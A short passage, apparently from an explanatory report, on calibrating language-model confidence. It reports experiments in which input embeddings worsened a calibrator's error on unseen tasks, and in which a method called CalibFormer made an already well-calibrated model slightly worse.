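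Dhar and colleagues also gave the calibrator an embedding of each input, a list of numbers that represents its content. This raised the average ECE on unseen tasks from 5.4% to 8.5% and the Brier score from 0.381 to 0.394. When they shuffled the order of the numbers during training, so that the calibrator could still use the similarity between inputs but could not memorise subjects, the ECE fell to 5.7%. Features that describe the input can lower refinement error on the tasks used for fitting, but the calibrator may learn which subjects the model often gets wrong in those tasks, and these patterns can be wrong for other tasks.

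CalibFormer can worsen the calibration of a model that needs no correction. On one set of product reviews, Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 4.9% without calibration and 5.4% with CalibFormer. A temperature fitted from the prompt raised the ECE to at least 7.0%.
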